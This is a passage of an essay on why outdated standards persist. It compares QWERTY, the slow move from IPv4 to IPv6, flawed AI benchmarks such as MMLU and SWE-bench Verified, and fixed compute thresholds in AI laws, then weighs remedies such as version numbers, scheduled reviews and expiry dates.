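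More recent research suggests that QWERTY was a good solution to a problem that no longer exists. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) describes a test using the text of a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words. On the early Remington design, QWERTY used neighbouring type bars in succession only 146 times, against 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. Galbraith and Kay reject the idea that QWERTY was an accident and argue that it still suits modern typing, because common letter combinations often alternate between the hands.

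David's history of QWERTY is still a plausible account of how an early lead can last. But QWERTY is an example of harmful lock-in only if it was worse than its rivals, and David's history doesn't establish that. Liebowitz and Margolis undermine the evidence that QWERTY is inferior, though one keyboard can't show that markets always escape a bad standard.

Laboratory evidence is also inconclusive. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) reported that in 60 rounds of competition between two platforms, Hossain and Morgan's volunteers never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, but it disappeared when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. Whether people escape a worse platform may therefore depend on details that are hard to observe in a real market.

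### IPv6 after 30 years

The internet is a clearer case because its old standard has an undisputed fault. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, far fewer than the number of connected devices. The IETF published the first specification of IPv4's successor, Deering and Hinden's *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*, in December 1995 and replaced it with a revised one three years later.

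*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that IPv6 accounted for more than half of access to Google for the first time on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. The average across the four sources tracked by the Internet Society, Ford's organisation, was 43%. The share ranged from 73% in France to 4% in Egypt, with Spain at 10%.

These figures mostly count people who can use IPv6, and the share of traffic may be quite different. The network engineer Randy Bush pointed out that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at Seattle's internet exchange (*More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, 2026). One exchange can't represent the whole internet, and its traffic excludes popular videos that providers store closer to their customers.

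*The IPv6 Transition* (Huston, 2024) explains why the switch from IPv4 to IPv6 has taken so long. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, so early adopters gained little. Computers that use only IPv4 can't communicate directly with computers that use only IPv6, so a network that adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 until everyone else has switched. Meanwhile, engineers found a way for many devices to share one IPv4 address. A company could set this up by itself, whereas IPv6 was of little use until others had it too. By 2024, an average of about seven devices shared each address.

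Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, thinks a one-day switch like ARPANET's in 1983 is impossible today because nobody is in charge of the internet. In 2024 he calculated that IPv6 would become universal in late 2045 if the recent trend continued in a straight line, but he did not present this as a forecast based on providers' plans.

APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) rejects the view that slow adoption means failure. Providers that had invested heavily in IPv4 wanted a return on that investment, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, often found it cheaper to start with IPv6. That is a fair defence of each provider's choice, but together they still have to pay for two protocols and the systems that connect them.

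### AI benchmarks that outlived their errors

AI evaluators depend less on one another than internet providers do, so a team could stop using a benchmark at any time. But flawed benchmarks can stay in use for a year or more after someone documents their errors.

MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, appeared in September 2020 and became a standard measure of general knowledge. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked thousands of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. In the virology section, 57% of the questions they analysed had errors. OpenAI still published MMLU scores for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, more than a year after the paper first appeared. The larger model scored about 90%. If correct answers are marked wrong on 6.49% of questions, a perfect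 model would score only 93.5%, so the benchmark could hardly separate the best models.

The customer-service test τ-bench has had a similar history. Zhu and colleagues described its faults in 2025, and the Princeton researchers still used it in 2026, with and without the known mistakes. Such repairs make the scores more accurate but harder to compare, because a reader has to know which tasks each team left out.

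SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, was replaced faster. It came out in October 2023, and ten months later OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that version too. It had examined 138 tasks that its model often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them were flawed. It also found signs that some of the answers were in models' training data. The error rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower, because OpenAI examined the ones most likely to have problems.

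Old benchmarks stay in use mainly because switching would break the comparison with earlier scores, as with the company's 100 questions. This lock-in is much weaker than IPv4's, but a 14-month delay spans nearly three model releases at Anthropic's recent pace.

### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use the number of computing operations in training to determine which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models above 10²⁶.

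| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Has anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Apparently not |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Apparently not; the first advice is due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The state legislature | Apparently not; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

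The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is older than either state law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it as a temporary reporting threshold until the Commerce Department could define a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had taken up the number. A temporary threshold can therefore outlast the rule that introduced it if others copy it.

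A fixed threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. If the largest training runs quadruple in size every year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be a tenth the size of the largest run 20 months later, so the law will cover models that are no longer among the most advanced. Mueller and Yoo's objection to SB 1047 also applies, because a dangerous model may fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

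The EU has partial remedies for both. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not. California has no equivalent, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations falls outside SB 53 regardless of its capabilities.

The thresholds in these laws may survive because there is no trusted test of danger and legislators lack an alternative that a developer can check before training begins. It is therefore too early to say that the laws are locked in to an inferior measure.

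### Matching the remedy to the cause

Typists, internet providers and legislators keep old standards for different reasons, so a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another.

| What holds the standard in place | Example | What would loosen it | What would still be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Typists who know QWERTY; companies that quote old benchmark scores | A period in which people use both versions | Persuading people to do the extra work |
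| Installed tools | Networks built for IPv4; evaluation software written for one test | New tools that still work with the old ones | Paying for two systems during the change |
| Legal reference | The 10²⁶ threshold in state law | Giving an agency the power to update the text | Stopping companies from capturing the agency |

Version numbers are the easiest remedy. To change a published RFC, the IETF issues a new one and marks the old one obsolete instead of editing it, so engineers know which text a product follows. If the company named its tests "virus test 1" and "virus test 2", readers could at least see when a score came from a flawed version. But publishing a new version doesn't make anyone switch to it, as IPv6 shows.

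The company could make its own switch easier by running both tests for a while. Suppose the two models that scored 66% and 80% on the old questions score 45% and 59% on the new ones. Both scores are 21 points lower, so the old 60% line corresponds to roughly 39% on the new test. The company can then compare new models with old ones. But two models are too few for a reliable conversion, and if the old line was in the wrong place, the new one will be too.

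A scheduled review makes someone check whether a standard still works. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, whereas CONSORT went 15 years between revisions. Five years is about 12 model releases at Anthropic's pace, so California's yearly review suits AI better. But reviewers can decide to change nothing, and in California they can only recommend changes.

An expiry date removes that option, because the standard lapses unless somebody renews it. Internet-Drafts already lapse after six months. This could be dangerous for a safety test, because if the virus test expired before a replacement was ready, the company might launch its next model without any test. Europe's experience with late standards suggests that replacements often won't be ready. Legislators could avoid the gap by making a stricter rule apply in the meantime, such as a compulsory laboratory trial. The company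 would then have a reason to help finish the new test on time.

Private test sets address a different problem, that models may learn the answers to public questions. Replacing the sets regularly, as in the quarterly updates Hassabis proposed, also prevents anyone from becoming attached to particular questions. However, outsiders found the errors in MMLU because they could read the questions. Had the set been private, its virology section might have stayed full of mistakes. Evaluators could publish most sets when they retire them, and show the ones that would help an attacker only to vetted reviewers. Mistakes would then be found after the next set had replaced the one containing them.

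Laws can also refer to a document that somebody else keeps up to date, but many legal systems limit this. When a US federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, it adopts one edition, and a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends its rule. In the EU, a revised harmonised standard gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

These limits slow improvements, but they also protect the public. If a law automatically adopted every new edition of a virus test, the committee that edited the test could change the law, and companies would have much more to gain from controlling the committee. The EU's procedure for the compute threshold is a possible compromise. An expert body could publish a new edition that became binding after three months unless elected representatives objected. Updates would not need a new law, and legislators could still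 block a test that seemed suspiciously lenient.
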